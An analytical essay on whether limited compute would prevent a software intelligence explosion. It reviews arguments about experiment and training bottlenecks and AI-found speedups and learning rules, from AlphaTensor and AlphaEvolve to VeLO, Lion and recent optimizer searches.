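Tom Davidson argues against an experiment bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply that even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 100. Davidson doubts that these estimates apply, because they come from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.

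Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could design better tests, stop unpromising runs early and make the code faster. If the learning algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The usual objection is that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips.

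That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but some of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, so discovery could have slowed without the slowdown appearing in the totals. The number of researchers was also growing quickly.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes a multiplier for extrapolation from small experiments. If results from runs a thousandth the size of the largest ones carry over, a laboratory can do 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But a fixed multiplier, however large, doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion, so a one-time improvement wouldn't be enough. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

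Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. If so, limited compute would hardly slow progress while AI multiplies research labour by 10 to 1,000, but could slow it a great deal beyond about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Anson Ho gives a similar software gain a 15 per cent chance, which is within Davidson's range, so their forecasts differ less than their arguments.

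### When training runs stop growing

The compute for training a finished model could be a bottleneck even if experiments needed no compute. Ho makes this argument for Epoch AI, starting from the finding that two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. Both are scale-dependent, so developers got more out of them simply by training larger models.

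A software-only explosion is supposed to happen on a fixed stock of chips, so this source of progress would disappear just when recursive improvement was meant to take over. Ho writes that an explosion seems less likely to him than it did before he looked into the question, but he doesn't think the bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out.

The transformer's history suggests that the effect may be milder than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers would have delivered a gain of about 77-fold even if every developer had frozen its training budget in 2017. That is about three-quarters of the 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets on a logarithmic scale, and only the remaining factor of 4.6 depended on larger training runs.

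A company with a fixed budget could still gain a lot from a new architecture, particularly now that the largest budgets are close to 10^27 FLOP. But it couldn't expect the gain to keep growing afterwards. To sustain the loop, AI researchers would have to find one such architecture after another, or a very large number of smaller improvements. Ho suspects this is hard, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. He concedes that a data center full of AI researchers better than any human might succeed where people haven't, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

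### Better data

Better data may avoid the training bottleneck, because a developer can improve a model's training examples without a larger training run. Ho suggests that better environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks on which models practise, might even be enough for an explosion. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, says that much past progress on data looks like something automated researchers could achieve by training models on different text and seeing which does best.

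The gains from data may also depend on scale, since careful filtering probably matters less for large models. The developer also has to obtain the data. Chan and colleagues note that in AI research, agents can try a change, observe the result and learn from it quickly. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive real-world work, which is another reason the acceleration could be narrow. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

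### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing an explosion. He calls this "lossy self-improvement", because more of the effort goes to waste as a laboratory adds agents and compute. He gives three reasons:

- Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. In Lambert's experience, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in later training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging other abilities.
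- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can make good use of three or four, few people can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas.
- People decide who gets the chips. A company may let agents run cheap experiments freely, but is unlikely to hand over billions of dollars of compute.

Lambert therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight. He argues from experience and gives no measurements. The limit on supervision seems to be loosening. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But Lambert's point about similar ideas would apply even if no person were involved.

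Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one result determines what to try next. The usual growth model ignores this, so given enough researchers, it would predict almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how much research can proceed at once. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, cause a similar delay, but developers can improve an existing model through further training in the meantime.

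### Evidence that would decide it

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover, as Ho and Whitfill propose. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, experiments would not be much of a bottleneck. Varying the number of AI researchers in the same way would show directly how well labour replaces compute.

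Another test would take many improvements found in small models and try them at increasing sizes, mainly to measure how the smallest experiment that gives reliable results changes as the largest models grow. The experiment bottleneck is weak if that size stays at, say, 10^21 FLOP while the largest runs go from 10^26 to 10^27. If it must always be 1 per cent of the largest run, a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of useful experiments, and the bottleneck is strong. The same runs would show which gains grow with scale, and therefore how much progress would be lost if training budgets stopped growing.

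Only a few companies have enough compute to do this near the frontier. They could help more cheaply by publishing how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Several years of this data would let Whitfill and Wu replace the ratio they assumed with actual ratios, and might show which of their two estimates is more accurate.

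## Where do AI-found speedups fall, from AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve?

A shortage of compute for experiments mostly doesn't limit the search for faster code, because a computer can often time a new kernel in seconds. Testing a new learning rule, however, takes a training run, sometimes a large one. This difference may be why many of the best-known AI discoveries about computing are speedups.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

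The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Each of his products multiplies a combination of entries from one matrix by a combination of entries from the other, for example

(a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂)

Adding and subtracting the seven products then gives the four entries of the answer. The method also works when the entries are matrices, so one can use it again to compute each product. Each level saves an eighth of the remaining multiplications.

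A three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, records which products of entries go into which part of the answer. Finding a method with seven multiplications is the same as writing this tensor as a sum of seven simple tensors. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search as a single-player game. The game starts with the full tensor, each move subtracts a simple one, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. A neural network chose the moves and learned from its own games, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go.

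Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) notes that it works only in an arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. Neural networks don't use that arithmetic. DeepMind also had AlphaTensor look for methods that ran fast on particular chips, and reported that they multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than commonly used methods. These methods don't seem to have entered the standard software for training neural networks.

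Methods that use fewer multiplications don't always save time, because they need extra additions, which move more numbers to and from memory. Engineers have been trying to run Strassen's method on GPUs since at least 2011. *FalconGEMM* (2026) is an attempt to beat a chip's peak rate with a method that needs fewer operations.

AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in 2023, applied a similar approach to sorting. Each move in its game added one processor instruction to a program, and the reward depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. It found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written version DeepMind compared it with. AlphaDev's routines were adopted in a widely used C++ standard library. DeepMind reported speedups of up to 70 per cent for very short lists, but only about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than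 250,000 items.

Both systems found throughput gains. AlphaDev's routines reached far more users, but training a neural network involves very little sorting.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a specially designed game. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to edit ordinary code, so it can work on any problem where a program can score the answers. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the scoring function. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

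1. It picks an earlier program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model replies with edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
3. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It saves the program and its score in a database, which supplies the programs for later prompts.

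*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model producing mutations and the scoring function determining which ones survive. The database also keeps some variety, because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that helps later. To save compute, AlphaEvolve can try each program on easy tests first and drop those that fail.

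The first version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. When Novikov and colleagues replaced the pair with a single small model, the search for matrix multiplication methods performed worse. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better, which is half of a feedback loop in which each improves the other.

People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematical projects in which experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also cannot handle problems that need experiments done by hand.

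AlphaEvolve also worked on AlphaTensor's problem, but didn't treat it as a game. It started from a program that looks for the simple tensors by gradient descent, and improved that program through 15 successive mutations. It changed the update rule, added random noise to help the search explore, and added terms to the loss that pull the numbers towards whole and half values. The improved programs found methods that beat the best known ones for 14 matrix sizes. For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, they found a method with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting in 56 years. However, multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the method saves nothing on 4×4 matrices of real numbers, which are what neural networks use.

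Changing an update rule and a loss function counts as algorithm design under the rule in *AI4AI-Bench*. But the program was learning how to multiply matrices, so the result was a faster computation. AlphaEvolve can edit learning rules, and the kind of gain it finds depends on the program people give it and the score they ask it to improve.

### Scheduling Google's machines

Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle. An early version of AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could run a job:

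score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job needs half of each, and −5.25 if the job needs 20 per cent of the free processor capacity and 80 per cent of the free memory. The formula therefore gives higher scores to machines where the job uses up both resources at a similar rate, which leaves less of either stranded.

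The researchers developed the formula on a simulator of Google's data centers, tested it on more recent workloads and then used it on all of the company's machines. On average, it recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, though most of the benefit may go to services other than AI.

### One per cent of Gemini's training time

The most often cited gain came from speeding up a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A chip multiplies large matrices in small tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations before and after. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. The researchers collected real matrix shapes from the kernel's users, developed the rule on half of them and tested it on the rest. With this rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the one Google's engineers had written, and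 Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. The search took days, compared with several months for engineers.

These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the kernel used. If it became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7 per cent. If p is its original share of the training time, then

p × 0.187 = 0.01

so p is about 5.3 per cent. (If the 23 per cent refers to the fall in running time, p is about 4.3 per cent.) By Amdahl's law, an instantaneous kernel would save only about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time. A second speedup of the same size would save about 0.8 per cent of the original time, and a third about 0.7 per cent.

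Whitfill and Wu use this gain as their example of recursive self-improvement. It meets the loosest definition, since a Gemini model helped to train its successors, but the feedback is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 4.5 points. If Google spent the saved time on 1 per cent more training, the score would therefore rise by less than 0.07 points, about a fifteenth of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so ordinary growth provides the same benefit in a little over two days.

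### Faster attention

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention on GPUs by editing low-level code that a compiler had already optimised. In the configuration the researchers chose, the kernel became 32 per cent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15 per cent faster. Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) described the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5 per cent.

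That configuration came from a transformer used for inference, so the speedup makes a finished model faster to run. It would do little directly for a developer who has slightly too little pre-training compute to reach a new ability. It could help more with reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate many long attempts, but attention is only part of that work. If attention took a sixth of the running time, as it did in the small model that He and colleagues timed, a 32 per cent speedup would save about 4 per cent of the total.

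All three changes increase throughput, and the researchers protected the results differently in each case. The scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, and the tiling rule changes how the kernel divides its work but not what it calculates. For FlashAttention, the researchers compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input.

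### AlphaEvolve in 2026

In 2025, AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. The design software independently caught the same waste at a later stage, which limited the benefit. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. It quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that one counterintuitive circuit went directly into the next generation of chips. Such changes raise the hardware limit itself, but only as fast as factories can make new chips.

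Other results from that year are ordinary engineering. AlphaEvolve took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data). It also reduced extra writes to storage in Spanner, a Google database, by 20 per cent. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

Some customers reported much larger speedups. The software company Schrödinger sped up both training and running its models of molecular forces by about four times. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and also improved the model's quality. Faster execution alone can't improve quality at a fixed amount of training, so Klarna's result must include some other change or extra training. Without details of what AlphaEvolve edited, we can't tell how much of the result came from faster execution and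 how much from better learning.

Several other 2026 results were improvements to models. For example, AlphaEvolve helped a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid find workable solutions to more than 88 per cent of its problems, up from 14 per cent. This gain goes beyond faster execution, but a better model of a power grid doesn't write better code, so it doesn't feed back into AlphaEvolve.

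### Competing with Nvidia's kernels

AI systems have also written faster kernels for Nvidia's chips, where matrix multiplication is hard to speed up because the company's engineers have been tuning it for years. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a language model that learned to write these kernels through further training on GPU code, followed by reinforcement learning, first on kernels in general and then on matrix multiplication. Across 1,000 matrix shapes on Nvidia's A100 chip, its kernels were 22.0 per cent faster than the usual function in PyTorch, which many researchers use to train neural networks. They were 11.4 per cent faster than the strongest baseline, an Nvidia library that tries several of its own kernels and keeps the fastest.

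How much time a developer saves depends heavily on what the new kernels replace. Matrix multiplication took 55.9 per cent of the computing time in the program that He and colleagues measured. At that share, the new kernels would cut total computing time by about 10 per cent for a developer who had been using the ordinary function, and by less than 6 per cent for one who had been using Nvidia's best.

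### The exponent is exactly 9/4

All the speedups at Google and on Nvidia's chips keep the standard way of multiplying matrices, which takes about n³ operations for two n×n matrices. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, because doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, and log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, or ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

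By 2025, decades of work had shown that the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, was below 2.371339. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered this bound to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve helped design a better optimiser for a calculation that people had already formulated. OpenAI then released AI-generated proofs that took a new approach, through polynomial multiplication. These brought the bound below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October.

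OpenAI's proof showed that such methods exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built an explicit method with a lot of help from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave another. Pass's starting point is a way to get several products from fewer multiplications. Suppose one wants to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. Instead of multiplying A by each one, he multiplies it by the c differences

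Eⱼ = Pⱼ − z × Pⱼ₊₁

where z is the polynomials' variable. When he shifts the results by powers of z and adds them up, everything in the middle cancels:

A×E₁ + z×A×E₂ + ... + z^(c−1)×A×E_c = A×P₁ − z^c × A×P_(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap, so one can read off A×P₁ from the low powers of z and then recover the other products one at a time. A further trick from OpenAI's proof uses the empty gap between the two terms to hold part of one more product. This gives c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, though the polynomials being multiplied are slightly longer.

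Pass repeats this in many variables and turns the saving into a recipe like Strassen's, which multiplies large matrices by using fewer products of smaller blocks. The exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The top of the fraction reflects the extra length and the bottom reflects the extra products. With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, slightly better than the record from August, and with c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows, the fraction approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

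On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI checked the value of the exponent in the proof assistant Lean, in a version that doesn't allow division. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the proof rules out a large improvement that AI systems might otherwise have found.

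### Does the new method help with training?

The proof also shows that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n by n matrices. For matrices of 10,000 by 10,000, a plausible size in AI training, the standard method uses 10^12 multiplications and the minimum is 5 × 10^8. In principle, that leaves room for a 2,000-fold reduction.

No known method comes anywhere near this minimum at such sizes. Pass calls his method "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. A rough calculation from his formulas suggests that it would use fewer multiplications than the standard method only for matrices with more than 10^60 rows, which no computer could store.

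Other methods use blocks of a more manageable size. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) cites one that divides a matrix into a 44×44 grid of blocks and has the best exponent of any exact method with fewer than 1,000 blocks along each side. Such methods still have to save more time than their extra additions take. They are also awkward for chips that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, because the sum of two 4-bit numbers may need five bits, and rounding it back to four introduces a new error.

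Even if someone found a practical method close to the minimum, the time needed to move data to and from memory would limit the speedup at this size to roughly 11-fold on Nvidia's GB200. The 9/4 result is a major discovery in mathematics, but it has not yet sped up AI training. If it became practical, it would increase throughput.

### What Anthropic's speed test allows

Anthropic tests each new Claude model specifically on its ability to speed up code. Claude rewrites a small training program, runs it, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic calls the test a miniature version of an experimental research loop, but people choose the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well Claude chooses goals.

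If Claude kept the arithmetic the same, the starting program ran at no more than 1/52 (1.9 per cent) of the speed the hardware allowed, whereas many real training runs reach about 40 per cent.

The speedup may include changes to how the small model learns, if the correctness checks allow them. For example, if the check only required the trained model to reach a loss of 3.3, Claude could introduce an update rule that gets there in half as many steps. The measured speedup would be twofold, the same as if a better kernel had halved the time per step. The new rule would fail a check that compared the final weights with those from the original program, because it leads to different weights. Anthropic says only that the code has to pass the same correctness checks, which makes the models' results comparable but doesn't show whether the gains came from faster computation or better learning.

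A better model scores no higher under either check. If Claude found a rule that lowered the loss to 3.0 but took as long to run as the original program, the test would record no improvement. The test also can't reveal a capability-ceiling gain, because it measures only time. A search can reward better learning if its score measures the quality of the trained model. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a program that trains an image classifier and is scored partly on the classifier's accuracy. In their example, the language model proposes a larger network and adds weight decay, and both edits change what the classifier learns.

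## Where do AI-found learning rules fall, from learned optimizers to Lion?

Computer searches for better learning rules are much older than AlphaEvolve. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) traces the search for simple update rules back to the 1990s. Much of the work since then has tried to improve the optimizer, the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes in the weights.

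### From gradient descent to Adam

Gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. If one weight's gradients are typically 1,000 times as large as another's, a learning rate small enough for the first weight barely moves the second.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight. One follows the gradient, g, and the other follows its square. With the usual settings, the rule is

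m = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / √v

(The full rule also corrects for the averages starting at zero, and adds a tiny number to √v so that the computer never divides by zero.)

Suppose a weight's gradient is always 0.01. Then m and √v both settle at 0.01, and each step moves the weight by the learning rate. The weight moves just as far if its gradient is always 10. If the gradient alternates between 10 and −10, √v is still 10, but m stays within about 0.5 of zero, so each step moves the weight only about a twentieth as far. Adam therefore takes large steps where successive gradients agree and small ones where they conflict. Most developers of language models have used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

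### VeLO, an optimizer that is itself a network

Researchers can also train a neural network to produce the updates instead of writing a better formula. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) did this at the largest scale tried until then. For each weight, its optimizer runs a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, which takes information about that weight's gradients and outputs the change to make. A larger network uses the loss, the fraction of training completed and some statistics about each layer to set the weights of the tiny networks. VeLO can therefore follow a different rule in each part of a model, and it learned without instruction to change its step sizes during a run.

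Training VeLO involved two nested loops. In the inner loop, VeLO trained a small model from start to finish. In the outer loop, the researchers changed VeLO's weights slightly at random, compared the final losses of the models it trained, and moved its weights in the direction that worked better. These models included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, or roughly four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips.

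On 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip, VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam every time. VeLO had no tuning, while Adam was tuned by trying 15 learning rates. VeLO was more than 4 times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14 per cent. It also beat a close relative of Adam on more than 85 per cent of the tasks, although that optimizer had 1,000 tuning trials for each.

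But VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. Training was unstable for a language model with 8 billion parameters, and VeLO did worse than an untuned standard optimizer that used a quarter of the batch size. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still. Very few of VeLO's own training tasks had involved models even a twentieth of the size at which it began to fall behind.

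Rezk and colleagues then independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, though its loss on held-out images was the lowest of the six. VeLO also still needed tuning. The user has to tell it how many steps the run will take, and changing that number could determine whether it reached the target in time.

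Fixing this by training the optimizer on larger models would take an enormous amount of compute, because the outer loop learns only from complete training runs. The resulting optimizer might still fail on models larger than those it was trained on.

### AutoML-Zero

VeLO's designers fixed everything except the update rule. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a much wider search, for both the model and the way to train it. The search started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, modified the programs at random, and kept the ones that learned best.

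When random neural networks labelled the data, the evolutionary search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent. When the researchers started the search from an existing algorithm, it adapted that algorithm to the task. It added something like dropout when the task required regularization, and a falling learning rate when the model had to learn quickly.

It's remarkable that a random search could find these methods, but people had already invented all of them, so rediscovering them gave developers no compute-efficiency gain. The tasks were also tiny, so the search could not have identified a rule that helps only large networks.

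### Lion

Lion came from a narrower search. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and used an evolutionary algorithm to add, delete or alter lines. The program could use 45 mathematical functions and store two numbers per weight between steps, as Adam does.

Good programs are rare in this space. When the researchers tried two million random programs on a cheap task, the best was much worse than AdamW. Evolution did better, partly because it started from AdamW and partly because the software detected programs equivalent to earlier ones, which cut the computation needed about tenfold. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one chip. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days on chips that were already old, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's chip time.

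Many of the programs did well only on the small tasks of the search. The researchers tried the promising ones on a task 10 times as large, and those that still beat the baseline on a task 100 times as large. The core of the program they chose was

g = arcsin(clip(g))

m = 0.101 × g + 0.899 × v

v = 1.109 × m − 0.109 × g

update = m / √(m × m)

There was also a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step overwrote, so it did nothing. People did the rest of the simplification. They deleted the arcsine and the clipping, which limits extreme gradients, after finding that neither affected quality. The last line divides m by its own size, which leaves only its sign. The second and third lines together amount to a single slow average, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The result was Lion:

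u = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (u + λ × old weight)

m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. Apart from that decay, every weight moves by the same amount at every step, and only the direction varies. A single gradient reverses the direction only if it opposes the average and is more than nine times as large. Hand-designed optimizers had used signs before, but Lion uses one average to set the direction and a slower one to track past gradients. It did worse when the researchers made the two averages the same.

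Lion stores one number per weight instead of two, so one vision model needed 8 chips instead of 16. Each step was also 2 to 15 per cent faster. These savings resemble a throughput gain, but Lion produces different weights, so it fails the output test.

The reported compute-efficiency gains were larger. In one comparison of image classifiers, Lion cut pre-training compute by up to 5-fold. That comparison was with an AdamW model twice the size of the Lion model, but an AdamW model of the same size was still behind after four times as many steps. Lion cut compute by up to 2.3-fold for image generators and up to 2-fold for language models trained on a collection of books.

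On a much larger text collection, Lion made no difference to the loss of language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, although their average benchmark scores rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better optimizer helps less when the dataset is large and high-quality. This matters because the largest developers train on that kind of data.

### Do the gains survive tuning and scale?

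In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to check how much of the reported gains came from uneven tuning. For the smaller models, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change improved the results. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's results and calculated how much more data AdamW would need to match each of the other optimizers.

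Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Many inventors of new optimizers had claimed a twofold speedup over that recipe. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast.

Lion no longer had a consistent advantage over AdamW. It was sometimes slightly better and sometimes up to 5 per cent slower, and its disadvantage grew with model size. Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on the collection of books, but their null result on a larger text collection fits the newer comparison better.

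People designed the fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap. Lion and Adam treat each weight separately, whereas these two treat a layer's weights as a matrix and adjust the update as a whole. Muon evens out the update so that a few directions in the matrix don't dominate it. Chen and colleagues concede that the functions they gave their search didn't include those needed for advanced optimizers such as Shampoo, on which Soap builds. The search therefore couldn't have found some of the optimizers in the family that later did best.

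Even Muon's lead over AdamW seemed to shrink with scale, from as much as 1.4-fold for the smallest models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with Muon and AdamW averaged about the same on ten benchmarks (66.98 and 67.15, respectively). Extending the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

That prediction now looks too pessimistic. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both optimizers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. Part of the earlier decline may have come from the settings. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and fully checked the extrapolation only for AdamW. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites a study in which a new optimizer's advantage could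 disappear if its settings didn't scale correctly. It cites another in which the data savings shrank as models grew, so the decline may be partly real.

The ranking also depends on the training conditions. Soap overtook Muon when models trained on much more text, and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other rules above Muon. Wen and colleagues think Muon ranked lower there mostly because the paper's most carefully tuned experiments used smaller batches. An AI agent that tests a new optimizer on one model, with one batch size, could easily pick one that does worse than its rivals under other conditions.

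### New objectives

A search can also change what the optimizer is trying to minimise. When developers train a language model on people's preferences, each example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common method called direct preference optimization calculates a number x, which rises as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and uses the loss

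log(1 + e^−x)

Lu, Chan and Holt (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked a language model to propose alternatives. They trained a model with each proposed loss, reported the scores back and asked for more. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends the usual loss with an exponential one:

(1 − a) × log(1 + e^−x) + a × e^−x

where the weight a depends on x. Both ingredients were familiar, but the blend was new, and it also worked on tasks outside the search.

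DiscoPOP changes how an already pre-trained model answers, so it's hard to express the gain as pre-training compute. The search also took a lot of compute, because testing each proposed loss required a run of preference training. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) tried to use less compute by searching for a loss on simulated robots and then applying it to language models.

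Sakana AI, whose researchers helped find DiscoPOP, reports that its ShinkaEvolve system wrote a new load-balancing loss for mixture-of-experts models. Such a loss discourages the router from sending most tokens to the same few experts. In reinforcement learning for language models, *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that found variants of GRPO with better results than the original. Each candidate needed a complete training run, which limited how many the agents could try. The paper leaves testing the variants on models of other sizes to future work.

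### A reinforcement learning rule that a machine discovered

A reinforcement learning rule determines what an agent should predict, such as its future reward, and how it should learn from those predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that discovered both. It was trained only on toy environments, but the rule it found still worked reasonably well on Atari video games.

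A larger version appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) explain on the project's web page, *disco rl*, that the discovered rule uses predictions unlike the standard ones. Some identify large rewards coming fairly soon, and others indicate how uncertain the agent will be about its next action.

The rule beat earlier hand-designed ones on Atari, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), a blog summary of the article. It also worked on three other sets of games that were not used in the search. A second search with more varied environments produced an even better rule.

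The original search used about 600 million steps of experience in each of 57 Atari games, or 34 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure with smaller agents. *GREMLIN*'s own search used about 225 million steps in total, on randomly generated games with much simpler inputs.

A higher score at the same budget suggests a compute-efficiency gain. The published comparison doesn't show whether the rule also raised the capability ceiling, because the older rules might have caught up with more training.

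### Optimizers and architectures from 2026

Language models now run searches that once relied on random mutation. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. One proposes hypotheses, another turns them into short optimizer programs, a third tests the programs, and the fourth reviews the results. The winning optimizer, RS-MR, modifies Muon. It rescales the rows of the averaged gradient, applies Muon's operation, and then weakens the parts of the update that conflict with the current or past gradients.

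RS-MR's loss was 0.57 per cent lower than Muon's on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. With the scaling exponent of 0.15 from the earlier examples, that is equivalent to about 4 per cent more compute if the loss could fall to zero, and about 8 per cent if half of the loss is irreducible.

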